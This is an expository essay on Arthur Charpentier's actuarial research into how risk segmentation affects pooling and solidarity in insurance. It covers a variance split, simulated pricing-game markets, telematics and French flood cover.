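# Arthur Charpentier on segmentation, mutualisation and solidarity in insurance

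## The theoretical argument: what finer risk classes change and what they leave alone

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a certain payment. Many people pay a premium, and the insurer uses that money to compensate the few who have an accident or a fire in a given year. French actuaries call this *mutualisation*; the usual English term is risk pooling. Insurers also sort customers by age, address, type of car and so on, and charge each class its own price. This practice, known as segmentation or risk classification, looks like the opposite of pooling. The worry that ever finer classes will leave nothing to pool is common enough among French actuaries to have its own word, *démutualisation*.

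Arthur Charpentier, an actuary and professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, has examined this worry from several angles. In a five-page article in issue 103 of *Risques*, a French insurance review, Charpentier, Denuit and Elie (2015) asked whether segmentation and pooling are two sides of the same coin (*Segmentation et mutualisation, les deux faces d'une même pièce?*). Michel Denuit is an actuarial mathematician at UCLouvain in Belgium, and Romuald Élie was then at the Université Paris-Est Marne-la-Vallée. A companion article a few pages later, *La mutualisation est-elle soluble dans le big data?* (2015), addressed a more alarmed version of the question, whether pooling dissolves in big data.

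Charpentier and Denuit had already set out the mathematics for an answer in a textbook they wrote a decade earlier. The answer depends on distinguishing between sharing bad luck and sharing the cost of being a bad risk, which people usually treat as one thing when they talk about "sharing risk".

### What a pool does, and why insurers divide it

The pure premium is the expected loss on a contract, before expenses and profit. A driver with a 10% chance of one claim of 1,000 during the year has a pure premium of 100. The driver costs the insurer either nothing or 1,000, with a standard deviation of 300, so an insurer with only one such customer is gambling. With 100 independent customers like this, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer falls to 30, and with 10,000 it falls to 3. The insurer can then promise to pay every claim while charging each customer a little over 100.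 Pooling in the actuarial sense means only this effect of the law of large numbers.

Noumedem Djieuzem's actuarial thesis *De la communauté à l'individu* (2022), written at the insurer BNP Paribas Cardif, is about how to measure pooling and gives two conditions for it, independence and homogeneity. Independence matters because averaging over the houses in a valley does not help when one flood reaches them all. Homogeneity matters less, because averages also stabilise for unequal risks, provided the losses are independent and none is enormous relative to the rest. An insurer that knows half its drivers are careful and half careless can predict their total claims well without knowing which driver is which, but it cannot charge them differently.

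Barry and Charpentier (2022) argue in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that competition forces insurers to charge different rates for different risks. Without competitors, an insurer could charge everyone a single rate equal to the average risk. But once a rival offers good risks a lower price, the insurer with the single rate is left with the bad ones, which economists call anti-selection. Insurers therefore group customers into classes by combinations of characteristics, such as drivers under 30 who live in a city. The actuary estimates each class's expected loss from past claims, usually with a regression model, and this estimate becomes the pure premium for everyone in the class.

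### Splitting the variance

Let S be the loss of a policyholder drawn at random from the portfolio, Ω everything that determines how risky this person is, and X the part of Ω that the insurer observes and uses in its tariff. The policyholder pays the pure premium E[S|X], the expected loss given X. The insurer bears the difference, S − E[S|X], which is zero on average but can be positive or negative. The argument concerns how the variance of S is divided between the policyholder and the insurer.

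Noumedem Djieuzem traces the answer to the third chapter of Denuit and Charpentier's 2004 textbook, and Barry and Charpentier refer to a 2005 volume by the same pair. In *Tarification en assurance dans un contexte concurrentiel*, slides for a talk in Paris, Charpentier and Élie (2016) labelled the answer's terms "mutualisation" and "solidarité". The derivation only requires applying the law of total variance twice.

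Suppose the insurer has no information. Everyone pays E[S], the premium does not vary at all, and the insurer carries the whole of Var[S].

Now suppose it has full information, so that X is the same as Ω. The law of total variance gives

Var[S] = E[Var(S|Ω)] + Var(E[S|Ω]).

The quantity E[Var(S|Ω)] measures how much losses differ by luck among people who run the same risk, and the insurer bears this variation. Var(E[S|Ω]) measures how much expected losses differ between people, and policyholders bear this variation through unequal premiums.

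Real insurers sit somewhere in between, with partial information. The same law, applied to X, gives

Var[S] = E[Var(S|X)] + Var(E[S|X]).

Here the insurer's share, E[Var(S|X)], is a mixture, because people in the same class need not be alike. To separate the ingredients, apply the law again inside each class. Since Ω contains X,

Var(S|X) = E[Var(S|Ω)|X] + Var(E[S|Ω]|X).

Averaging over the classes and substituting produces the full split:

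Var[S] = E[Var(S|Ω)] + E[Var(E[S|Ω]|X)] + Var(E[S|X]).

- E[Var(S|Ω)] is mutualisation: pure chance among identical risks.
- E[Var(E[S|Ω]|X)] is solidarity: differences in true risk between people whom the tariff treats as the same.
- Var(E[S|X]) is what policyholders bear through differing premiums.

The mutualisation term does not contain X, so it stays the same when an insurer adds variables to its tariff or drops them. The total is also fixed, so any increase in the spread of premiums from segmentation reduces solidarity by the same amount.

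### Four groups, two factors, four tariffs

Charpentier and Élie illustrated the split with a model in which Ω consists of two factors, X1 and X2, and an insurer can base its tariff on neither factor, X1 alone, X2 alone, or both. Their slide on it links to the 2015 article. The numbers that follow are made up to illustrate the model.

Every claim costs 1,000, and the portfolio has four groups of equal size. People with neither risk factor have a 4% chance of a claim. Factor X1 adds 8 percentage points and factor X2 adds 4, so the four probabilities are 4, 8, 12 and 16%. The average is 10%, and the variance of the loss is 1,000² × 0.10 × 0.90 = 90,000. The variances within the groups are 38,400, 73,600, 105,600 and 134,400. Their average, 88,000, is the mutualisation term.

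| Factors in the tariff | Premiums | Mutualisation | Solidarity | Borne through premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| X2 only | 80 and 120 | 88,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| X1 only | 60 and 140 | 88,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| X1 and X2 | 40, 80, 120 and 160 | 88,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

In the row for X1, people without the factor are a mix of 4% and 8% risks, so they pay 60, and people with it are a mix of 12% and 16% risks, so they pay 140. Everyone's true expected loss is 20 above or below their premium, so the remaining solidarity is 20 squared, or 400.

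Financially, solidarity is a cross-subsidy: one group pays more in premiums than its expected losses, and the excess covers part of another group's. At the single price of 100, each member of the safest group pays 60 more than their expected loss of 40, and each member of the riskiest group pays 60 less than their expected loss of 160. Adding X1 to the tariff reduces these transfers to 20 per person, and using both factors eliminates them.

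Pooling continues however finely the insurer divides the risk classes. Suppose the portfolio has 10,000 policyholders, 2,500 in each group. Expected claims are 1,000,000 and the standard deviation of the total is about 29,700, roughly 3%, whichever tariff the insurer uses. Under the finest tariff, a person in the 4% group who has an accident still receives 1,000 against a premium of 40, and the money still comes from people who had no accident. The formula therefore supports a fairly definite answer to the question in the 2015 title: segmentation removes solidarity but leaves pooling in place.

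Solidarity is never more than 2,000 of the 90,000 total variance, just over 2%, but that small share is the difference between everybody paying 100 and some people paying four times as much as others. Variance is therefore a poor measure of what segmentation does to household bills, though it is the natural one for an insurer worried about its results. Noumedem Djieuzem also objects to relying on variance alone, and tries entropy as an alternative measure of how mixed a portfolio is.

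### What the formula takes for granted

The split assigns solidarity to the insurer's side of the account, even though the good risks pay for it, because an insurer charging one price is exposed to the composition of its portfolio. Noumedem Djieuzem calls this structure risk. If the four groups turn up in shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40% instead of in equal numbers, the average expected loss becomes 120. At a single price of 100, the insurer then loses an average of 20 per policy, even with a million customers, because the loss comes from the mix of customers and does not average out like bad luck. The shortfall is 16 if the tariff includes X2, 4 if it includes X1, and zero if it includes both. Segmentation transfers structure risk to the policyholders, and a prudent insurer could want that even if it had no view about who ought to subsidise whom.

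The argument also assumes that each insurer keeps the same policyholders, but in a competitive market they switch. Noumedem Djieuzem reproduces a chart from the 2015 article in which four car insurers compete. One uses no rating factor, one uses age, one uses place of residence, and one uses both. The insurer with no factor ends up with a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) far above 100%. Only the insurer with both factors is in balance, but its niche of good risks is so small that it has nearly one chance in five of a worse ratio than the market as a whole. In the constructed example, an insurer left with 400 customers from the 4% group would face a standard deviation of almost 10 on a premium of 40, or about a quarter, compared with 3% for the large mixed portfolio. Its pooling is worse because it has too few customers, and an insurer with 400 customers and a single price would be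 no better off.

The formula treats E[S|X] as known, but the actuary has to estimate it. As Noumedem Djieuzem points out, each added factor makes the classes more homogeneous but also smaller, so the estimated premiums become unstable. Past some point, a finer tariff stops making premiums more accurate. With 100 people in the 4% class, one year's claims would give an estimate with a standard deviation of nearly 20 around the true value of 40.

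A deeper problem is that nobody has ever observed Ω. Barry and Charpentier write that the variable that would capture the risk perfectly "is never known". Yet Ω sets the border between mutualisation and solidarity. The illustration could include a third factor that nobody had thought of, which raises the claim probability by 4 points for half of each group and lowers it by 4 for the other half. The four groups would keep their averages and the claims data would look the same. But the mutualisation term would fall to 86,400, and the tariff with both X1 and X2, which seemed to contain no solidarity, would contain 1,600 of it. Part of what the actuary had attributed to luck would be a subsidy from people without the third factor to people with it.

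If Ω were detailed enough to include even the patch of ice and the moment of inattention, the loss would follow from it with certainty, E[Var(S|Ω)] would be zero, and there would be nothing left to pool. The claim that segmentation leaves pooling alone is therefore true by construction once Ω is fixed, and it cannot by itself refute someone who expects prediction to keep improving. Barry and Charpentier's reply is empirical. An insurer may learn that some people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year and others 1 in 10,000, but not who will die. That seems right for any data an insurer is likely to hold, although only evidence can settle how much of what we now call chance will stay unpredictable.

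Finally, the split is based on pure premiums, but customers pay commercial premiums. An insurer that knows both factors can still charge everybody 100, by adding 60 to the pure premium of the safest group and taking 60 off that of the riskiest. Customers then pay what they would if the insurer knew neither factor, but the basic formula doesn't capture this. Noumedem Djieuzem therefore adds a term for the insurer's margin, which can raise or lower cross-subsidies depending on how it varies with risk. Some of these transfers are unrelated to risk. The thesis cites the British financial regulator's finding that motor customers who had stayed more than five years paid over £370, while new customers paid £285. Loyal customers were subsidising new ones, which few people would call solidarity.

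### Is "solidarity" the right word?

The sociologists Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko distinguish three kinds of solidarity in insurance. Chance solidarity links the lucky with the unlucky, risk solidarity links people at low risk with people at high risk, and income solidarity links those who can afford to pay with those who cannot. The first two correspond closely to the terms of the variance split. Charpentier calls chance solidarity "mutualisation" and risk solidarity simply "solidarity". The difference is mostly one of labels, but readers used to the broader vocabulary could take "segmentation removes solidarity" to mean that it removes all mutual support, when people in the finest class still pay for one another's accidents.

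The formula bases premiums on expected loss alone, so it does not cover income solidarity, as in a health scheme that charges each member a percentage of salary. One can compute the transfers such a scheme makes between high and low risks, but the transfers from rich to poor need a separate calculation.

In *Mutuality and solidarity*, the actuary David Wilkie defines the terms differently. Mutuality is the principle of private insurance, under which people enter a pool and pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring. Under solidarity, people share losses and pay on some other basis, and the arrangement must be comprehensive and compulsory. By this standard, the 2,000 in the illustration would not count as solidarity in a voluntary market, whatever its effect on premiums, because the safest group is free to leave.

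Alain Supiot, a jurist at the Collège de France, criticises the confusion of two meanings of "mutualisation". In French law, he argues, the term belongs with the *mutuelle*, a non-profit body that people join freely and govern through elected representatives. A *mutuelle* may vary contributions with income or length of membership, but not with age or state of health. In economics, "mutualisation" means offsetting risks against each other by calculating probabilities, which goes together with sorting good risks from bad. Supiot holds that this confusion has for thirty years allowed people to present the insurance market as an agent of solidarity, and so to subject collective bargaining to the rules of free competition.

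One of Supiot's examples is a 2010 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on a pension savings scheme that German municipal employers and unions had set up by collective agreement. Germany argued that putting the scheme out to tender would be incompatible with its solidarity. The Court replied that an insurer chosen by tender could also guarantee the pooling of risks on which all insurance rests. But the variance split shows that every insurer pools risks under every tariff, so pooling does not show whether solidarity will survive. That depends on how the winner of the tender may set contributions. In a 2011 case about a French health scheme, the Court did consider how contributions were set, and it accepted the scheme's exclusive position partly because they were flat and did not follow the risk.

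On this point, Charpentier's vocabulary supports Supiot's argument more than it weakens it, because it separates the two things Supiot accuses others of merging. It doesn't address the other half of Supiot's complaint, that solidarity needs an institution to uphold it. Suppose a company charges all four groups 100 because it has not yet found out about X1 and X2, while a *mutuelle* charges them the same because it knows about both but is not allowed to use them. The formula gives 2,000 of solidarity in each case, but the company's will last only until it buys better data.

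## The simulated market: what competition does to a shared price

A company that charges everyone the same price because it cannot tell its customers apart may be unable to keep that price once a competitor buys better data, even if it has not bought any itself.

### One price against two

Suppose half of drivers are low risks, with a 6% chance of a claim of 1,000 during the year, and half are high risks, with a 14% chance. Their expected losses are 60 and 140. Insurer A charges everyone 100. Insurer B can tell the groups apart and charges low risks 60 and high risks 140. Drivers take the cheaper offer, so the low risks go to B and the high risks stay with A. For every 100 it collects, A now pays out an average of 140, a loss ratio of 140%, while B breaks even.

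A's price was too low for the customers it got, because it had expected a different mix. A would still lose money at 120, since the low risks have left and the high risks cost 140 each. It breaks even only at 140, which is the high-risk price. The low risks no longer subsidise the high risks, even though A never learned which customers were which and B has insured no high risks.

How fast this happens depends on how many customers shop around. If A starts with 1,000 drivers of each kind and half of the low risks stay out of habit, A collects 150,000 and expects claims of 170,000, a loss ratio of 113%. It could cover those claims by charging about 113, but the higher price would give the remaining low risks another reason to leave. The low risks may also gain less than the example suggests. If A is its only competitor, B could charge them 99 and keep 39 as profit. The price falls to 60 only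 when other insurers have B's information too.

Insurers often justify segmentation with this argument, as Charpentier, Barry and Gallic (2020) note in *Quel avenir pour les probabilités prédictives en assurance ?* When insurers and customers can all observe the risk factor, low-risk customers choose the cheap policies and the market settles at a separate price for each group, which economists call a separating equilibrium. But insurer B knows every driver's true expected loss, which no real insurer does. The outcome is less obvious when a dozen insurers each estimate the risks in their own way and customers choose among the resulting prices.

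### Actuaries in an artificial market

Charpentier helped set up a contest to test this. According to the announcement (*Pricing Game*, R-bloggers), he, Élie and Jérémie Jakubowicz gave each team two years of data on about 100,000 motor policies. The teams had to quote about 36,000 drivers a third-year premium for damage and injury to third parties. The organisers then acted as a price comparison site and matched drivers to insurers.

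Charpentier and Élie presented results in June 2016, in the same talk that contained the variance split. The rival tariffs carried labels from A1 to A14, and the talk described six of them:

- A2 charged everyone the same premium.
- A1, by an actuary at a French mutual, used generalised linear models. In motor insurance these regressions usually multiply a base premium by a fixed factor for each characteristic. The actuary cut age into four bands, let its effect vary with occupation, and smoothed the results by hand.
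- A8 and A9, also from a French mutual, used generalised linear models built with commercial pricing software. They left out claims above 15,000 and let the effect of age differ between men and women, which the European ban on pricing by sex would rule out in a real tariff.
- A11 and A12, by actuaries at insurance companies, used gradient boosting. This method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The raw models could give premiums below zero, and both actuaries had to correct for that. A11 used every variable but one, and A12 used them all.

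Charpentier and Élie illustrated the matching of drivers to insurers with quotes from six insurers for four drivers:

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 | Insurer 3 | Insurer 4 | Insurer 5 | Insurer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 787.93 | 706.97 | 1,032.62 | 907.64 | 822.58 | 603.83 |
| Driver 2 | 170.04 | 197.81 | 285.99 | 212.71 | 177.87 | 265.13 |
| Driver 3 | 473.15 | 447.58 | 343.64 | 410.76 | 414.23 | 425.23 |
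| Driver 4 | 337.98 | 336.20 | 468.45 | 339.33 | 383.55 | 672.91 |

They tried three rules for how drivers choose an insurer. Under the first, everyone takes the cheapest offer, so driver 1 goes to insurer 6 at 603.83. Under the second, each driver picks at random among the three cheapest, which for driver 1 are insurers 6, 2 and 1. The third favours the current insurer, which is randomly assigned at the start. Each driver stays if that insurer is among the three cheapest, and otherwise picks at random among four. If driver 1 started with insurer 1, the driver would stay there at 787.93, although insurer 6 is 184 cheaper.

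Driver 1's highest quote is 71% above the lowest, a large gap for one person and one kind of cover. The insurers also disagree about who is risky. Insurer 6 is the cheapest for driver 1 but quotes driver 4 twice as much as insurer 2 does. Insurer 3 is the most expensive for drivers 1 and 2 but the cheapest for driver 3.

### Why the whole market lost money

Under the second rule, the market's loss ratio was about 154%. Anti-selection against A2's single premium cannot be the main reason, because A2 was only one of many insurers. The insurers that segmented must also have lost heavily as a group.

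Much of the explanation probably lies in how customers choose among estimates. Every quote contains some error, and a driver who shops around tends to choose an insurer that has set the premium too low, an effect known in auctions as the winner's curse. The 24 quotes in the table average 468. Drivers who take the cheapest offer pay 363 on average, and drivers who pick among the three cheapest pay 402. If 468 were exactly enough to cover the claims, the loss ratio would be 129% under the first rule and 116% under the second, even though no insurer's prices were too low on average. With twice as many insurers, the three cheapest quotes would usually be further below the average, and the losses would be larger.

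That may not account for the whole 154%. Charpentier and Élie rescaled the tariffs so that every insurer would collect the same average premium if it insured the entire portfolio, and A2 charged every customer that average. If it was too low for the third year's claims, every insurer would have lost money even without the effect of customers' choices, and the 154% would include that loss.

The rescaling is useful because it stops an insurer from winning customers by being cheaper overall, so differences in the results come from how each tariff ranks and separates the drivers. But it also prevents insurers from adding a margin, their ordinary defence against losses. A real company with a loss ratio of 154% would raise its prices or go out of business, so the figure is not a forecast for any real market.

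The customers were also invented. They had no preference for a brand or a local agent, and under the third rule a careful driver was as likely as a careless one to stay with the same insurer. This affects anti-selection, because a flat price unravels faster than the simulation would show if low-risk drivers compare prices more often than high-risk drivers, and it can last for years if they compare less often.

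Charpentier and Élie concluded that it is hard to predict how models will behave in competition. Their final chart plotted each insurer's market share, on an axis from about 5 to 11%, against its loss ratio, on an axis from 100 to 220%. Insurers of fairly similar size could therefore have very different loss ratios. This complicates the lesson of the two-insurer example, that an insurer charging a single price is exposed to a rival that knows more. An insurer can also charge many prices without knowing more, and then it attracts the customers it has underpriced.

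### Competitors that respond

The slides also noted that the game had so far shown nothing about whether prices converge, or about insurers that use information on their competitors' prices. Each team submitted its tariff only once. In the two-insurer example, that would mean stopping when A has a loss ratio of 140% and has not yet reacted.

Charpentier returned to the game several times. Freakonometrics' *Third Actuarial Pricing Game* (2017), a post on Charpentier's blog, opened a new round to students as well as practitioners. In *Insurance*, the abstract of a talk in Montreal, Charpentier (2019) described the most recent edition as a "dynamic version". According to the abstract, the games were meant to address how to relate a single fair premium for a whole population to a highly segmented one, at a time when big data had widened the range of premiums on offer. Another edition was in preparation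 when Charpentier (2020) presented *Insurance pricing in a competitive market* at a seminar for economists at Aix-Marseille.

Charpentier's university also helped organise a larger contest. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Organizations Launch a Global Data Science Competition* lists Imperial College London and several national actuarial bodies as partners, and describes a simulated market based on real motor insurance data. Each entry competed against nine others for the same set of policies. This was repeated many times with a different nine, which reduced the influence of luck in the draw of opponents. Players could revise their prices using weekly leaderboards.

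In the contest's forum thread *Can you clarify what the markets and the participation rates are?*, the player simon_coulombe worried about entries that charged everybody the average. The player thought such an entry would probably take half the market by selling to everyone with an above-average risk. "I'd love to adverse-select them to bankruptcy," the player added, but feared that too few policies would be left for the other nine competitors. An organiser replied that the basic flat-price entry failed a profitability rule and would never reach the market. The organiser also expected players to learn that charging exactly the predicted claims was not always profitable. The winner's curse predicts this, and the organiser's expectation suggests that competitors who get feedback add margins instead of repeating the losses of the first game.

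Dutang, Albrecher and Loisel study such reactions more formally in *Competition among non-life insurers under solvency constraints*. They model the market as a game in which insurers set premiums while taking account of the market premium, their market share and their solvency. They look for Nash equilibria, in which no insurer can gain by changing its own premium alone, and Stackelberg equilibria, in which one insurer sets its price first and the others respond. Prices need not fall to cost when sellers respond to one another. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pricing algorithms that could settle on prices above the competitive level, though in a market for a generic product with no risk classes.

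### When nobody may classify

The anti-selection argument shows that an insurer acting alone can't keep a shared price against a rival that segments. Charpentier and colleagues point out that if classification is not allowed, the market can stay in equilibrium, with low risks subsidising high risks. The argument therefore doesn't establish that competition makes segmentation inevitable, although people often draw that conclusion from it.

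In the two-insurer example, suppose the law forbids both A and B from using the factor that separates the groups. B can no longer offer 60 to low risks only. If it offers 95 to everyone, it attracts everyone and loses 5 per policy on average. The price of 100 therefore holds, with low risks paying 40 more than their expected loss and high risks 40 less. The rule has to bind every competitor. A *mutuelle* that has promised its members not to use the factor, while a competitor remains free to use it, is in the same position as insurer A.

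B may still be able to sort customers without asking them anything. Suppose it launches a policy that pays half of each claim and costs 35. The expected payout is 30 for a low risk and 70 for a high risk. A low risk who switches saves 65 in premium and gives up cover worth 30. A high risk would give up cover worth 70 to save 65, and so stays with A. B makes a profit of 5 per customer, and A is again left with the high risks. The best-known model of this problem, by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, assumes that insurers cannot tell who is risky. Picard (2009) explains that if each insurer offers only one contract, the model has no equilibrium in which everyone buys the same contract, and it may have no equilibrium at all.

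A ban on classification leaves insurers in much the same position as if they could not see the risk, so on this model a ban alone would not protect the shared price. However, the result depends on how insurers expect their rivals to react. Charpentier and colleagues refer to a 1977 model by Charles Wilson, in which insurers anticipate those reactions. Before launching the half-cover policy, B considers that A may withdraw its loss-making policy at 100. The high risks would then come to B as well, the average payout would rise to 50, and B would lose 15 on each policy it sold for 35. If B expects this, it does not launch the policy, and the shared price survives. A regulator could also protect the shared price by fixing the terms of the cover along with the rating factors.

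Low risks can also leave by not insuring at all, as some will when the price is 100 and their expected loss is 60. If half of them do, the break-even price for the remaining customers rises to about 113, just as it did when they left for a competitor. The danger is smaller for third-party motor insurance, which drivers must buy, than for optional cover. Members of a compulsory monopoly can neither switch to a rival nor drop out, even if it is badly run. French compulsory health insurance works this way, which helps explain why Wilkie made compulsion part of the definition of solidarity.

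Segmentation may not leave consumers as a whole better off. Charpentier and colleagues cite 1980 work by Paul Kleindorfer and Howard Kunreuther, who showed that more information does not necessarily improve consumers' welfare. Paying for the information can itself raise premiums. If A and B both spend 5 per customer on data, low risks pay 65 and high risks 145. The average bill rises from 100 to 105, although drivers have exactly as many accidents as before. The economic case for segmentation is stronger when a price of 60 brings in people who would otherwise go uninsured, or when a higher premium persuades someone to drive less. When drivers have to buy the cover anyway and cannot change the factor behind the price, segmentation mostly moves money from one group to another.

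## Observed practice: how far data have individualised insurance

Segmentation moves money only between people an insurer can tell apart. Telling them apart is much easier than predicting what will happen to any one of them, as an example in the 2020 article by Charpentier and colleagues illustrates.

### Twenty deaths among 1,000 people

In a group of 1,000 insured people, 20 die in a given year. A model gives each person a probability of death, and the actuary chooses a threshold. Everyone above the threshold counts as a predicted death and everyone below it as a predicted survivor. The true positive rate is the share of the 20 people who died who were above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of the 980 survivors who were above it. Moving the threshold changes both rates. A ROC curve plots all the resulting pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis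 and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

If the model gives everyone the same 2% chance of dying, a threshold above 2% flags nobody and a threshold below it flags everybody, so the curve is the diagonal between those two points. Flagging people at random would do equally well. An oracle gives 100% to the 20 people who will die and 0% to everyone else. Its curve runs straight up the left-hand side of the chart, because it flags everyone who will die without any false alarms.

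Charpentier and colleagues simulated an intermediate case, in which a logistic regression produced probabilities of death from 1 to 3%. At a threshold of 1.5%, the model flagged 15 of the 20 people who died (75%) and 540 of the 980 who survived (55%). This is better than random selection, but 97% of the people flagged survived the year.

The same model is quite powerful for setting prices, even though it gives an insurer very little idea of who will die. The death rate was 2.7% among the 555 people it flagged and 1.1% among the other 445. On a one-year policy paying 100,000, an insurer could charge a pure premium of about 2,700 to the flagged group and about 1,120 to the others, instead of 2,000 to everyone.

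Better models raise the curve, but only up to a limit. Suppose half of the 1,000 people have a true probability of exactly 1% and the other half exactly 3%, and the insurer knows which half each person is in. Flagging the riskier half identifies, on average, 15 people who die and 485 who survive. A more complex model cannot improve on this, because the probabilities are already correct. Only new information that divides the two halves further could raise the curve.

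Charpentier and colleagues doubt that such information will ever bring insurers close to the oracle. Deep learning can classify images with almost no errors, but an insurer has to predict nearly a year ahead who will catch flu or have a burst pipe. Genetic tests explain only a small part of the risk of developing cancer, and extra data often add noise. These are reasons for doubt rather than measurements. The simulation assumed the range of 1 to 3%, and the curve could be much higher for, say, the medical bills of people with known chronic illnesses. Charpentier evidently considers the question open, since his publications listed on the SCOR Foundation's project page *Fairness of predictive models* include an October 2025 paper whose title is a question about whether massive data change the relation between collective certainty and individual uncertainty.

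Their argument also depends on the insurer fixing the premium before the cover begins. An insurer that revises its price every few months does not need to predict a year ahead.

### Watching people drive

Motor insurers have the best chance of individualising insurance, through telematics, which uses a device in the car or an app on the phone to record how someone drives. It can measure distance, hours at the wheel and types of road. Insurers previously had to rely on rough stand-ins for these, such as age.

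Barry and Charpentier (2020), in *Personalization as a promise*, asked whether these data were changing how motor insurers set prices. They argue that statistics and insurance developed with the same aggregate viewpoint, which revealed regularities that nobody could see by looking at individuals. Predicting for a single driver would reverse that viewpoint, but in the research on telematics models they found that the reversal had not yet happened. A model can use driving data without giving up classes. For example, kilometres driven can go into an ordinary regression alongside age and type of car, and the premium is then an average for people who drive about that much.

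According to *The revolution that did not happen* (2022), attempts to transform French car insurance pricing with big data failed. The possible explanations it considers include organisational and cognitive inertia and normative barriers.

Charpentier and Vamparys (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance*, found that a significant gap remained between the disruption people had expected and what insurers were doing. Xavier Vamparys is a researcher at the engineering school Télécom Paris. The two identify eight obstacles to behaviour-based pricing, and the evidence one can find for them differs a good deal in kind:

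- The collective nature of insurance. The support here is statistical. An insurer needs the claims of many people to estimate the risk of one, and the 1,000-person example shows how much chance remains afterwards.
- Entrenched beliefs at some insurance companies. This is a matter for sociologists, and the French study's "cognitive inertia" points the same way.
- Problems in collecting data and using them for personalised prices. The technical literature bears this out. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) notes that researchers have concentrated on predicting the number and size of claims, and have done much less on how to turn those predictions into prices.
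- Insurers' limited interest in new models. The pricing game suggests a reason, since its organisers found it hard to predict how a model would perform against competitors. That is indirect evidence at best.
- Policyholders' reluctance to use connected devices. Insurers' own marketing hints at it. La Personnelle's *Je suis prudent au volant. Ça mérite bien une récompense !* (2017), a leaflet from a Quebec insurer, advertised savings of up to 25% to careful drivers who joined its telematics programme. Drivers who were eager to be watched would need less persuading, though the company may also have wanted to attract good risks.
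- The difficulty of explaining the prices. There is a regulator's review on this, but it cuts both ways. Fei Huang, an associate professor at UNSW in Australia, reports that the country's financial regulator looked at five motor insurers in 2026. None had explained the key factors behind the premium in its quote and renewal documents. Opaque pricing is only an obstacle if somebody insists on an explanation.
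- Insurer inertia. The French study gives organisational evidence for this one, although from outside it is difficult to distinguish inertia from a sensible decision to wait.
- Ethical and societal objections. Some of these have become law, as with the European ban on pricing by sex, so the evidence is unusually firm. Objections without a law behind them are harder to weigh.

The list does not rank the obstacles, though it matters a great deal which ones are holding personalisation back. Inertia and poor data may fade in a few years, but insurance will remain collective. Charpentier and Vamparys raise both possibilities in their subtitle, which asks whether personalisation has failed or is suffering from "delayed ignition".

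### Signs of movement since then

There is some evidence for delay. The 2017 leaflet for the Quebec programme mentioned only savings. By 2024, La Personnelle (2024) offered a 10% discount for joining, but only for six months. A personalised premium then replaced it, and this could go up or down with the customer's driving. On an annual premium of 1,000, the discount is worth 50 over the half-year, after which a driver with bad habits may pay more than before.

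The change also weakens the condition that prices be fixed in advance. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* treats telematics pricing as a sequence of decisions, in which the insurer repeatedly observes, predicts and adjusts the price. Such an insurer may be no better at predicting an accident months ahead, but it can adjust the price in June in response to what it observed in May. The driver then bears some uncertainty about future premiums that an annual contract would have left with the insurer.

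Other accounts are more sweeping. ESSEC Metalab, at a French business school, describes usage-based motor insurance as moving from a niche into the mainstream. In the American trade press, Green (2026), *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling*, reports that better data are letting insurers move beyond broad rating groups towards individual risks, while regulators want assurances first. An article from Australia's Actuaries Institute is more cautious and calls AI adoption "K-shaped", with some insurers, and some teams within the same insurer, moving much faster than others. Cevolini and Esposito (2025), in *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, describe an industry that has been experimenting with technological innovations for 20 years.

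The Quebec terms are the strongest evidence here because customers sign them, but they come from one company. The 2025 finding of a gap between promise and practice probably still holds for most of the market, though it looks least secure for motor insurance.

### Why cheaper premiums can still be a slippery slope

In August 2025, the same year as the article with Vamparys, Charpentier warned in *The Conversation* that cheaper personalised premiums are a slippery slope (the piece is on the SCOR Foundation's list). The warning is about where personalisation leads, so it is compatible with the finding that insurers have made little progress towards it so far.

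An optional discount can end with every driver paying their own expected loss, even if nobody chose that outcome. Suppose five drivers have expected losses of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and each pays 100. Their insurer offers an app that reveals a driver's expected loss, and charges exactly that amount to anyone who installs it. The drivers at 60 and 80 install it and save money. The other three have an average expected loss of 120, so their shared price has to rise to 120, and the driver at 100 now has a reason to install the app too. The remaining two then face a price of 130, so the driver at 120 also installs it, and the last driver pays 140.

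The app was voluntary throughout. The insurer only had to rank the drivers, which a model far less accurate than the oracle can do, and it needed neither a competitor nor the ability to foresee an accident. Most of the eight obstacles slow this process, but none reverses it once enough low risks have accepted. If the first two drivers dislike being tracked, or if the app measures risk badly, the price of 100 may last for years.

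Insurers may know a lot about their customers' risks despite slow adoption. Vamparys (2022), in *Intelligence artificielle et assurance*, argued that AI allows insurers to infer hidden facts from the data they hold, so that an insurer may know more about a customer's risk than the customer does. Economists have usually assumed that the customer knows more. If Vamparys is right, part of the solidarity in today's tariffs survives because insurers have not acted on what they could find out.

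### French flood cover, where solidarity is law

French insurers cannot use better data to set individual rates for natural disaster cover. Under a 1982 law, anyone who insures a home against damage is also covered for natural disasters such as floods. Customers pay for this through a surcharge on the ordinary premium, at a rate the government sets for the whole country. The rate began at 5.5%, soon rose to 9% and reached 12% around 2000. It has been 20% since January 2025. A household with an ordinary premium of 300 pays a surcharge of 60, whether it lives on a hilltop or beside a river. Nearly all insurers pass part of the risk to the Caisse centrale de réassurance, a public reinsurer backed by the state.

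Insurers still set the ordinary premium themselves. In mainland France it covers storm damage, and insurers segment it more by area than by individual. ACPR's *Dérive sinistralité climatique et mesures d'adaptation* (2026), a review by the French insurance supervisor, describes insurers that combine several kinds of data to draw geographic pricing zones. According to the review, when actuarial projections of climate losses are too uncertain, these insurers turn to expert judgement, go through claims one by one, or reason from the weather.

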